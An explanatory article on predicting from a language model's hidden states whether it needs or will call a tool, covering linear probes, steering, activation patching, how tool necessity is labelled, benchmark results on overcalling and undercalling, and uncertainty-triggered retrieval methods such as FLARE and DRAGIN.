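# Predicting from a language model's hidden states when it will call a tool or search

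## How a model calls a tool and how its hidden states are read

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. It therefore lacks facts newer than its training, and it makes mistakes in long arithmetic. Developers give models tools to work around these limits. A tool call is structured output that asks outside software, such as a search engine or a calculator, to run and return a result. Models often search for facts they could have recited, which wastes money and time, or answer without a tool when that answer will be wrong.

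Several research groups have found that a model's activations, measured before it writes anything, predict both whether it can answer without a tool and whether it is about to call one. Measuring activations requires access to the model's weights, so nearly all the experiments use open-weight models, mostly with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

### One request, from prompt to call

Suppose Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters, has a web search tool, and a user asks it what year humans landed on the Moon. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a question that needs no search.

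Qwen's *Function Calling* guide describes how a model calls a tool. The application sends the model a list of functions along with the user's question. The model either answers or writes a call that names a function and its arguments. The application, not the model, runs any function the model calls. It then adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again to write the reply the user sees.

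The question is a small part of what the model receives. The prompt scaffold surrounds it with role instructions, descriptions of the tools, and a template for the format of a call. In Qwen3's layout, given on Qwen's *Key Concepts* page, a system message lists each function in JSON, a machine-readable notation, and tells the model to write any call as a JSON object between an opening and a closing tag. The user's question comes next, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For the Moon question, the call might contain `{"name": "web_search", "arguments": {"query": "first Moon landing year"}}`. Scaffolds can be long. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) used coding prompts of several hundred tokens and telecom support conversations of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools available in the telecom conversations.

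A tokenizer splits all this text into tokens, so "tokenization" becomes "token" and "ization". The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to its configuration file. In each layer, attention brings information into a position from other positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden states at one position, taken layer by layer, as the model's running state for that token, which researchers call the residual stream.

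In these models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The last token of the prompt is therefore the only one in the prompt whose hidden state can reflect the whole scaffold and the whole question. The model also predicts the first token of the reply from that hidden state. Most of the studies measure hidden states at this point, called the pre-generation position.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for each of the 151,936 entries in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

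One entry in that vocabulary is the tag that opens a tool call. A token list posted in a Hugging Face forum thread, *How to understand the special tokens?*, has it as entry 151657 of a Qwen tokenizer, a single token where ordinary text of that length would usually take several. The Mistral and Granite model families have opening markers of their own. This makes the call decision easy to measure. As Gong and colleagues point out, one only has to check whether the opening token has the highest score of all candidates for the first output token. If it does, the model calls; if an ordinary word scores higher, the model answers directly. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, write the same comparison as a probability:

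P(call) = p(opening token) / [p(opening token) + p(best other token)]

Suppose the opening token has a logit of 12 and the highest-scoring alternative has 11. In a comparison between these two tokens, the rest of the vocabulary cancels out, so P(call) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the software always picks the top-scoring token, the model makes a call whenever P(call) is above 0.5.

The check works less well when the model writes something else first. In Qwen3's thinking mode, the model reasons in text before replying, so the opening token may arrive hundreds of tokens later. Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off. Also, only a valid call counts. When Sun and colleagues told Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it tended to write that it would call one but never produce the call. Its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

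### Linear probes

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can't be interpreted just by looking at it. One way to read it is the logit lens, which applies the final scoring matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This needs no training, but it shows only information that already resembles an upcoming token, and a property like "this request needs a search" is not a token. To read such properties, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the hidden state. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study what the intermediate layers of a network contribute.

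A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function σ maps this sum plus b to a value between 0 and 1, which we can treat as the probability that the label is "yes".

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the label is "needs the tool", and the probe has w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. A request with h = (2, 0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe predicts "yes". A request with h = (0.5, 1) gives 0.75 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.75, and σ(−0.75) is about 0.32, so the probe predicts "no". A straight line in the plane separates the two predictions, and w points across it towards "yes". In 4,096 dimensions the line becomes a flat surface, but w is still a direction,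 which is why papers in this field use the terms "necessity direction" and "call direction".

Training finds the w and b that give high p to the examples labelled "yes" and low p to the others. The language model does not change. Sun and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers into one long input, which would give the probe roughly 147,000 weights in a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-8B. They had 900 training examples. With so many more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so a good score on the training examples does not show that the probe will work on new ones. Sun and colleagues added a penalty on large weights and tested the probe on 2,250 tasks it had not seen. Cheng and colleagues kept back 30% of their data for testing.

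### Scoring a probe

The studies report two main measures, AUROC and MCC. Eight invented requests are enough to show how they work.

| Request | Needs the tool? | Probe output | Prediction at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.92 | yes |
| B | yes | 0.71 | yes |
| C | yes | 0.40 | no |
| D | no | 0.65 | yes |
| E | no | 0.35 | no |
| F | no | 0.22 | no |
| G | no | 0.15 | no |
| H | no | 0.08 | no |

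AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher output than a random "no" case. Three "yes" cases and five "no" cases make 15 pairs. The probe orders every pair correctly except C and D, so its AUROC is 14/15, or 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) scores the yes-or-no predictions in the last column. It uses the counts of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

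MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

In the table, TP = 2, TN = 4, FP = 1 and FN = 1, which gives (8 − 1)/√(3·3·5·5) = 7/15, or 0.47. A perfect classifier scores 1, one whose predictions are unrelated to the labels scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Cheng and colleagues treat 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate to good and anything above 0.5 as good to strong.

They chose MCC because their labels are imbalanced. They had Qwen3-8B try each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator, and counted a problem as needing the tool if the model failed at least once. Only 578 problems met that criterion, so a useless classifier that always predicted "not needed" would be right 86% of the time. It would get no credit under MCC (strictly, the formula becomes 0/0).

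An AUROC from one paper and an MCC from another are hard to compare, because a probe can rank requests very well and still give poor decisions with a badly chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold in the table from 0.5 to 0.38 moves request C to the correct side and raises MCC from 0.47 to 0.77. AUROC stays at 0.93 because the ranking has not changed.

### Steering and activation patching

A high score on unseen requests shows that the hidden state contains information about the label, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could surely tell an English prompt about the Colosseum from an Italian one, yet the model may retrieve "Rome" in the same way in both languages. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

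Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) took the mean hidden state at the pre-generation position over requests that ended in a call, subtracted the mean over requests that did not, and called the difference v. During a run they replaced h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from calling. At α = 1 this moves the average no-call state onto the average call state. They mostly used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, so the push was several times the natural gap between the two groups. If behaviour flips at that strength, the direction can affect the call, but it might do little at the sizes that occur in normal running. A large enough push in any direction may also disrupt a model, so controls matter. Esakkiraja and colleagues tried a vector of similar size from an unrelated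 true-or-false task, and it flipped no decisions. In one of the models Gong and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-9B, subtracting the call vector at 1.5 times its normal length removed every call in a test set, but subtracting a random vector of the same length removed 73.8% of them.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another, so the researcher no longer has to pick an arbitrary size for the change. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, runs the second to get the normal answer, and then runs the second again with one hidden state replaced by the corresponding one from the first run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that state carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the output.

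*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what a patch tests. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the state is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If an output appears only when components A and B are both active, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still off, but disrupting A alone removes the output. The paper adds that a patch reveals only what differs between the two prompts, and that some networks contain backup components that take over when a main one fails, which makes the main component look less important than it is.

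### Needing, registering and calling

About the Moon question one can now ask three separate things, and each has its own kind of evidence.

Whether a model needs a tool depends on the model as well as the question, since a small model may fail where a large one succeeds. Researchers test this by removing the tool and checking the model's answers, but they differ in how much failure they require before counting the tool as necessary.

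The usual evidence that a model internally registers its need for a tool is a probe that predicts, from the hidden state alone, whether the model would fail without the tool. Cheng and colleagues call the output of such a probe the model's "cognition" and write of what the model "believes". The measurement supports only the claim that a weighted sum of activations rises and falls with the need for the tool.

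Will the model call? Here it is enough to look at what it writes.

Models often call a tool they don't need (overcalling) or fail to call one they do need (undercalling). Sun and colleagues counted 864 tool calls by Qwen3-1.7B on 750 easy tasks, most of which a model could solve without tools. The model overcalled even though a probe could predict the need for a tool from its hidden states with an AUROC of 0.89 across the whole test set. In a case of undercalling, Cheng and colleagues counted 2,085 arithmetic problems on which Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator, and the model answered 1,559 of them without it.

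Registering is the hardest of the three to test. When steering along a call direction works, a call appears or disappears, so the effect can be counted. Cheng and colleagues steered with their call probe and flipped most of the mistaken decisions they tried it on. They did not steer with their necessity probe because, they say, no output faithfully shows what the model has registered, and they describe that probe's results as correlational.

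## What it means for a model to need a tool

To train a probe to predict tool necessity, researchers have to label each request as needing the tool or not, and they disagree about how. Some ask a person or another model to judge the request. Others check whether the model fails without the tool, or compare its accuracy with and without it. These methods can give the same request different labels, so two probes for "tool necessity" may have learned to predict different things.

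### Labels that ignore the model

MetaTool, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether a model can judge if a user's request needs a tool. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reproduces a version of its prompt, which lists four reasons to use one: the request involves real-time or external data, needs specialized inputs or outputs, belongs to a domain beyond a language model's abilities, or calls for personalization. The model answers yes or no with a short reason. One example request is "Are there any loopholes that hackers can exploit on my website?" No model can inspect a website from memory, so the same label is correct for every model. Cheng and colleagues object that earlier work mostly covers obvious cases like this one, with labels from human annotators or a strong model.

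Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, used a judge model. They took questions from an existing function-calling benchmark and had Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, decide whether each one required a tool or whether a sufficiently knowledgeable model could in principle answer it. They kept the questions that required a tool and made up to three test items from each:

- the original question, where a tool call is correct (1,295 items)
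- a version with a required detail removed, where the model should ask for it (1,062 items)
- a related question that the supplied tool can't answer, where the model should admit this (1,295 items)

On a test where a direct answer is always wrong, eight openly available models chose the right behaviour only 43% to 51% of the time. When a question came with no tool, Llama 3.1 8B preferred a tool call 67% of the time.

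This is a good test of whether a model's behavior depends on which tools it has, but it can't supply labels for a necessity probe because every question in it needs a tool. The judge's criterion is also a poor fit for small models. A "sufficiently knowledgeable" model can correctly give many obscure dates that a 3-billion-parameter model gets wrong, and the small model would benefit from looking them up.

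### Labels that depend on the model

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a separate knowledge boundary for each model. Among the tasks that are solvable in some environment with the right tools, the boundary separates those the model can reliably complete by reasoning alone from those that need a tool. Nobody can observe this boundary directly, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with the probability p that the model succeeds without outside help, given what is in its context. If p is at least some threshold α, they count the task as solvable internally.

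The definition does not set a value for α, so it does not specify what counts as "reliably". In experiments, that depends on how many attempts the model gets.

Sun and colleagues gave each model one attempt. If it failed without tools, they labelled the task as needing one. They built a benchmark for this purpose, When2Tool, with 18 environments in three categories: computation, knowledge and execution (following a procedure without slips). Each category has five environments with single-step tasks and one with chains of three dependent steps. Every environment has three difficulty levels. Here is one environment from each category:

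| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | (39006255142 × 342002902703) − 702386298 |
| Knowledge | Year of the first Moon landing | Year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | Year of the Accord of Velmorath, an invented event |
| Execution | Days from January 3 to January 18 | Days from February 25 to March 10, 2024 | Day of the week of August 15, 2027 |

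There are 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks. The tools run locally, and a program checks the answers. The invented events guarantee that no model can know the answer, but they also make hard requests look different from easy ones, and a probe could detect that difference.

Averaged over six models, accuracy without tools was 69.4% on easy test tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones, but individual models differed widely. Qwen3-32B solved 82.8% of the easy tasks and Qwen3-1.7B only 37.0%, so many of the 864 calls that Qwen3-1.7B made on easy single-step tasks were probably justified. Llama-3.3-70B more clearly overused tools. It could solve about three quarters of the easy tasks without them, yet it made 1,482 calls on the same 750 tasks.

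Any mistake in the answer key would also become a wrong label. One worked example in the paper decodes "NWTPYE" as CIPHER, but shifting each letter back by 11 gives CLIENT. The error may only be in the write-up, but if the benchmark contains it too, the benchmark labels a model that answers correctly as needing the tool.

The ten-run test that Cheng and colleagues used, where a single wrong answer is enough, is stricter. They set the temperature to 0.7, which makes the choice of tokens partly random, so the ten answers can differ. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each run, and the runs are independent. It passes all ten with probability p¹⁰. The two criteria then give very different labels:

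| Chance of a correct answer (p) | Labelled "needs the tool" after one attempt | Labelled "needs the tool" after ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 65% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 97% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 99.9% |

A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gets all ten runs right only 35% of the time. The two labels are equally likely when p, the chance of a correct answer, is about 0.93, so the ten-run test works roughly like Wang and colleagues' rule with α set at 0.93. More runs make the test stricter. When Cheng and colleagues increased the runs from 5 to 10 and then 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% to 32.0% and then 34.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it rose from 22.5% to 28.2% and then 31.4%. Changing the temperature made less difference.

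Both criteria have drawbacks. With one attempt, the label for a question that the model gets right half the time is random, so no probe can predict it better than chance. Ten runs remove most of that noise, but a question that the model gets right nine times in ten usually gets the same label as one it always gets wrong. One could keep the accuracy itself instead of reducing it to yes or no. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025) plots tool use against the model's accuracy. A baseline model called tools about equally often at every accuracy level, while a model that the researchers had trained to take its own knowledge into account called them less often where its accuracy was higher.

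### How often calls match need

Cheng and colleagues then gave the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, and recorded whether the models called the tool. Combining these records with the ten-run labels gives four possible outcomes, shown here as percentages of all requests. The mismatch is the sum of the two middle outcomes, undercalling and overcalling.

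| Model and task | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 11.0 | 3.5 | 38.2 | 47.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 6.3 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 67.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 10.5 | 30.1 | 8.4 | 51.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 13.2 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 32.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 8.4 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 60.5 | 31.1 |
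| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 12.6 | 18.7 | 23.1 | 45.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 12.0 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 57.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 7.1 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 32.8 |

Whether a model overcalls more than it undercalls can depend on the task. Qwen3-8B mostly overcalled on arithmetic (38.2% overcalls against 3.5% undercalls) but undercalled slightly more than it overcalled on TruthfulQA, and Qwen3-4B did the reverse.

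A model that never called the tool would have a mismatch equal to the share of requests that needed it. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, that share is 26.3%, lower than the model's actual mismatch of 31.1%. Never calling would have produced fewer mismatches in seven of the eight rows, all except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic. Still, in most rows the models called more often when they needed the tool. One exception was Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic, which called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed it and 31% of those where it didn't.

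The mismatch rate also gives equal weight to wasted and missed calls, and a missed call need not lead to a wrong answer. A model that answers directly and is right 90% of the time will often count as undercalling. The figures therefore measure how often calls depart from a strict standard of reliability, not how often the decision causes an error.

Cheng and colleagues also had each model say yes or no to whether it needed a tool before answering the question, much as MetaTool does. On arithmetic, these responses matched actual need poorly, with an MCC between 0.07 and 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B said no to every TruthfulQA question. Asking also affected what the models did next. Qwen3-8B's decision to call a tool changed on 49% of the arithmetic problems. So a benchmark that asks models whether they need a tool may be a poor guide to what they do when they are just given a problem.

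### When a tool makes the answer worse

None of these labels depends on whether the tool would help. Suppose the model that is right 90% of the time on some question has a poor search engine, and is right only 80% of the time after searching. The ten-run test usually labels it as needing the search, even though searching makes it less accurate.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate need from what they call utility:

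utility = score with the tool − score without the tool

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a model that scores 0.9 without a tool can gain at most 0.1 from using one. Greater need leaves more room for a tool to help but doesn't guarantee that it will. Wu and colleagues tested this by having models describe 500 entities from real chat logs, with and without web search, while a judge model checked the facts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored at least 0.9 without search on 150 of the entities, and 32% of these descriptions scored lower with search. Of the other 350, 44% scored higher. Some of this difference would probably appear without search, because an answer that scores very high partly by luck tends to score lower on a second try. A second set of answers written without search would show how much.

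How much a tool helps also depends on how well the model uses it. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B called a calculator on 97% of problems and scored 0.02. When the researchers capped its calls at 20% of problems, it scored 0.14. The model needed help with the arithmetic but often failed to use the calculator properly. Stronger models can also gain little on average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the entity task without search and 0.86 when it always searched. Picking the better of the two answers each time, in hindsight, would give 0.94.

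A tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't call it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subject areas. One question in each pair needs a tool, such as a lookup of the current weather. The other question, such as "Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?", is on the same subject, but the model can answer it from memory and the tool can't help. Six models answered 98.2% of these second questions correctly with no tool available, but only 63.5% when the researchers added the unneeded tool.

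The drop in accuracy when the tool was available varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. When asked about an anemometer, it answered correctly without the tool, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.8% to 38.0% and called the tool in 76.0% of trials, so unnecessary calls may explain more of its failures than of Gemini's. GPT-OSS 20B lost about one percentage point, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost none.

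When the conversation already included a successful tool call, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but lost 232 others they had kept. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 23.4% to 64.4%, though such instructions also reduced some tool use where it was needed. The models saw each question only once per condition, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the six models tested. But the questions have short, checkable answers, and bias in the judge is very unlikely to explain a 76-point drop.

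This is a problem for any label that comes from removing the tool. Sun et al. and Cheng et al. both measure need in a prompt without tools, then study tool calls in a prompt with them. By their criteria, Flash-Lite doesn't need the weather tool for the anemometer question, but it fails to answer when the tool is available.

Offering a model a tool can also help even when the model doesn't call it. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, let Llama-3.1-8B search a collection of mathematical text or solved problems while it reasoned. They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a system that always retrieved documents before the model began reasoning.

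| Test | No retrieval | Always retrieve first | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% |

The model searched more often on harder MATH-500 problems, from 14.0% of the easiest to 60.4% of the hardest. Some of these searches helped. In one case, the model looked up how to factor the polynomial x⁴ + 4 and solved a problem it had failed without retrieval.

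The paper claims that the model did best when it chose not to search. It got 63.7% of those MATH-500 problems right, 19.5 points above the 44.2% for reasoning without retrieval. But the 44.2% covers all 500 problems, and the model skipped the search mostly on easier ones. Shakya and colleagues count 25 problems where retrieval helped and 25 where it hurt. If these cancel out, the overall gain of 32 problems came entirely from the 306 problems where the model never searched. Ordinary reasoning would then have solved about 53% of those, which reduces the gain to about ten points. That is still large for a tool the model didn't use, and the change of prompt may be responsible. The researchers also reported the best of several configurations, which tends to inflate a gain.

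### Should a model call only when it must?

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent should call an external tool only when doing so is "epistemically necessary", meaning that it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. Their main worry is that an agent that delegates tasks it could do itself will stop improving at them. Training usually rewards a correct final answer, however the agent got it, so an agent can earn the reward by calling a reliable tool without practicing or correcting its own reasoning. They base this prediction on how training works and don't test it with an experiment.

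The rule is partly a response to overcalling, which *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found across many models. Cheng and colleagues' table shows that undercalling matters too. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests for both, because recent work had concentrated on overcalling.

Wang and colleagues also argue that tools can't remove the effort a task requires, only move it from inside the agent to outside. They define the required effort as the smallest total that any successful strategy needs, so it is true by definition that no successful strategy needs less. This gives no reason to prefer reasoning to a calculator. Their argument about learning is stronger, but it applies only while training is changing the model's weights. A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't get worse at multiplication by using a calculator. Wang and colleagues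 accept a similar limit, saying that their position fits best where the aim is to develop intelligence, and less well where speed or optimal control matters most.

Another objection is that an agent may not know what it is missing. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that agents should check whether their evidence is ready before they answer, and should often act just to improve it. Its example is a Rubik's Cube behind an interface that shows one face at a time, so the agent can't work out the other stickers by reasoning. The strict rule would allow the agent to turn the cube, since the information isn't in its context. The two positions differ on checks that the agent could skip, like repeating a measurement, and on cases where the agent is confidently wrong. If a country has changed its prime minister since the model was trained, the model may estimate that it can answer reliably, and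 under the strict rule it then shouldn't search.

The rule also ignores how good the tool is. If p is the model's accuracy without the tool, q its accuracy with it, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of a call, calling pays when

(q − p) × L > c

Suppose a model's accuracy without search, p, is 0.9, a wrong answer costs $10 and a search costs one cent. With a good search engine that raises accuracy to 0.99, a search cuts the average cost of errors by 90 cents, so it is worth making. With a poor one that lowers accuracy to 0.8, searching isn't worth it at any price. Wang and colleagues' rule compares p with a threshold α and doesn't use q, the accuracy with search. The model therefore answers directly with both engines if α is 0.85 and searches with both if α is 0.95, making one wrong decision in each case.

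## Token uncertainty and attention as signals to retrieve

To apply rules like these, a system has to estimate p, the model's chance of being right without the tool, for each new request. Next-token probabilities are the evidence that takes the least extra compute, since the model produces them anyway. From 2023 on, researchers built retrieval systems that monitor these probabilities as the model writes and run a search when they indicate too much uncertainty. Unlike a probe at the pre-generation position, these systems get no signal until the model has started to answer. Current models usually write their own search calls, and researchers now use the best-known of these systems, FLARE and DRAGIN, mainly as baselines.

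### FLARE

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built FLARE around text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that they could reach only through OpenAI's API. FLARE works through an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence from the question and the answer so far, without any documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, FLARE keeps the sentence.
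3. If not, FLARE turns the draft into a search query, puts the documents it finds in front of the question, and has the model write the sentence again.

The trigger is therefore

retrieve if minᵢ p(tᵢ) < θ

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of its draft. At θ = 0 FLARE never searches, and at θ = 1 it searches for every sentence. Jiang and colleagues assumed that large models are well calibrated, so that a low probability often means missing knowledge.

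An error in the draft sentence makes it a worse search query. For example, if the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware, a search for that sentence may find pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore either removes low-probability tokens from the query or uses a second model to write a question whose answer is the low-probability phrase.

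Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on up to 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?", which require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. FLARE answered 51.0% exactly right, compared with 28.2% without retrieval and 39.4% with one search before answering. An older method that searches at every sentence, using the previous sentence as the query, scored 39.0%.

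The uncertainty trigger may account for little of FLARE's gain over the older method. Searching at every sentence, with the draft of the next sentence as the query, scored 48.8%, and removing the doubtful tokens from the query raised the score to 51.0%. Better queries can thus explain the whole gain, while the trigger reduced the number of searches. Accuracy stopped improving once FLARE retrieved for about 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, accuracy fell when FLARE retrieved for more than half of sentences, so retrieving less often did help there.

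### DRAGIN

FLARE treats all tokens alike, so an unlikely "the" can set off a search just as an unlikely surname can. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, weighted each token's uncertainty by how much it seems to matter. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and pᵢ(v) is the probability of v at position i. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The full score is

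score(tᵢ) = Hᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ, with aᵢ = max Aⱼᵢ over all later positions j

Aⱼᵢ is the last-layer attention from a later token j to token i, so aᵢ is high if at least one later token attends strongly to token i. The factor sᵢ is 0 for stopwords (common words like "the" and "of") and 1 for everything else. DRAGIN retrieves when any token's score exceeds a threshold θ.

Since aᵢ depends on later tokens, the model has to write past a token before DRAGIN can score it. When a token triggers a search, DRAGIN cuts the text back to that token, retrieves documents, and lets the model continue from there with the documents in its prompt. It builds the query from the earlier words to which the triggering token attended most. Both the scoring and the query building need attention scores, which many APIs don't provide.

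With Llama-2-13B, DRAGIN answered 30.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions exactly, compared with 24.5% for a single search at the start and 22.4% for FLARE. DRAGIN averaged 2.6 searches per question and FLARE 1.6. Su and colleagues also tested timing separately on IIRC, a set of questions about passages that leave out some of the necessary information. Every method used the last complete sentence as its query, so only the timing of the searches differed. DRAGIN scored 18.7%, searching at every sentence 17.1%, and FLARE 12.8%. DRAGIN's timing was therefore better than that of the other two, but a single search before the model began to write scored 19.6%.

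### Two equally uncertain tokens

Suppose a model writes "Although Portugal disliked the Pope's line, it signed a treaty with Spain in 1494", and the next sentence refers back to the year. For the first word, the model gives a probability of 0.4 to "Although", 0.3 to "Though", 0.2 to "While" and 0.1 to "Whereas". For the year, treated as one token for simplicity, it gives 0.4 to 1494, 0.3 to 1493, 0.2 to 1495 and 0.1 to 1479. Both distributions have an entropy of 1.28, using natural logarithms. The attention values and thresholds here are invented.

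| | "Although" | "1494" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Highest attention from a later token | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Stopword factor | 0 | 1 |
| DRAGIN score | 0 | 0.77 |
| FLARE, θ = 0.5 | retrieve | retrieve |
| DRAGIN, θ = 0.6 | continue | retrieve |

Both methods search, but DRAGIN does so only because of the year. FLARE would have searched even if the model had given the year a high probability and only "Although" a low one. That search would be pointless, because the four candidates for that word mean the same thing and no document could help the model choose between them.

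DRAGIN distinguishes the two tokens mostly by its stopword list. If the model is uncertain between "film" and "movie", DRAGIN may search unnecessarily, because both are content words. The attention weight can instead prevent a search that is needed. If the highest attention weight from any later token to the year were 0.3, the score would be 0.38 and DRAGIN would not check the doubtful date. A year that is the last token of an answer gets no score, because the formula uses attention from later tokens.

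### Training a model to ask for documents

Another approach is to fine-tune the model to write a retrieval marker itself, so nobody has to choose a threshold. *Self-RAG* (2023) trained a model to produce "reflection tokens" along with its ordinary text. One kind controls retrieval and takes the values yes, no or continue. Others indicate whether a retrieved passage is relevant and whether it supports what the model wrote.

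Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, used a simpler method called Adapt-LLM. They asked Llama-2-7B each training question once, without documents. When the model answered correctly, they added the question and its correct answer to the fine-tuning data. When it answered wrongly, they added two examples, one with the retrieval marker as the correct response and one with a relevant passage and the answer. Sun and colleagues later used the same one-attempt test of whether the model needs retrieval to label data for their probe, whereas Adapt-LLM uses the results to fine-tune the model itself.

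The model was trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. It produced the retrieval marker on 83.9% of questions. On those it scored 33.4% with documents and would have scored 9.9% without them. On the rest it scored 62.9% by answering directly, and documents would have lowered that to 57.7%. The marker therefore indicated quite well when documents would help, though it avoided few searches. Overall accuracy was 38.2%, against 36.6% for a model trained to retrieve every time. Skipping harmful searches explains only about 0.8 points of that gain (16.1% of questions times 5.2 points), so the rest probably comes from differences in training.

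Training likewise shapes when current models write the tag that opens a tool call. Search agents trained with reinforcement learning extend this approach by learning from rewards instead of labelled examples.

### Doubt about wording and confident errors

The "Although" problem affects any score computed from token probabilities. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may split its probability among phrasings with the same meaning, which makes it look less certain than it is. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that entropy reflects both missing knowledge and randomness that more knowledge would not remove. For example, a model asked to name any European city will have high entropy even if it could list them all.

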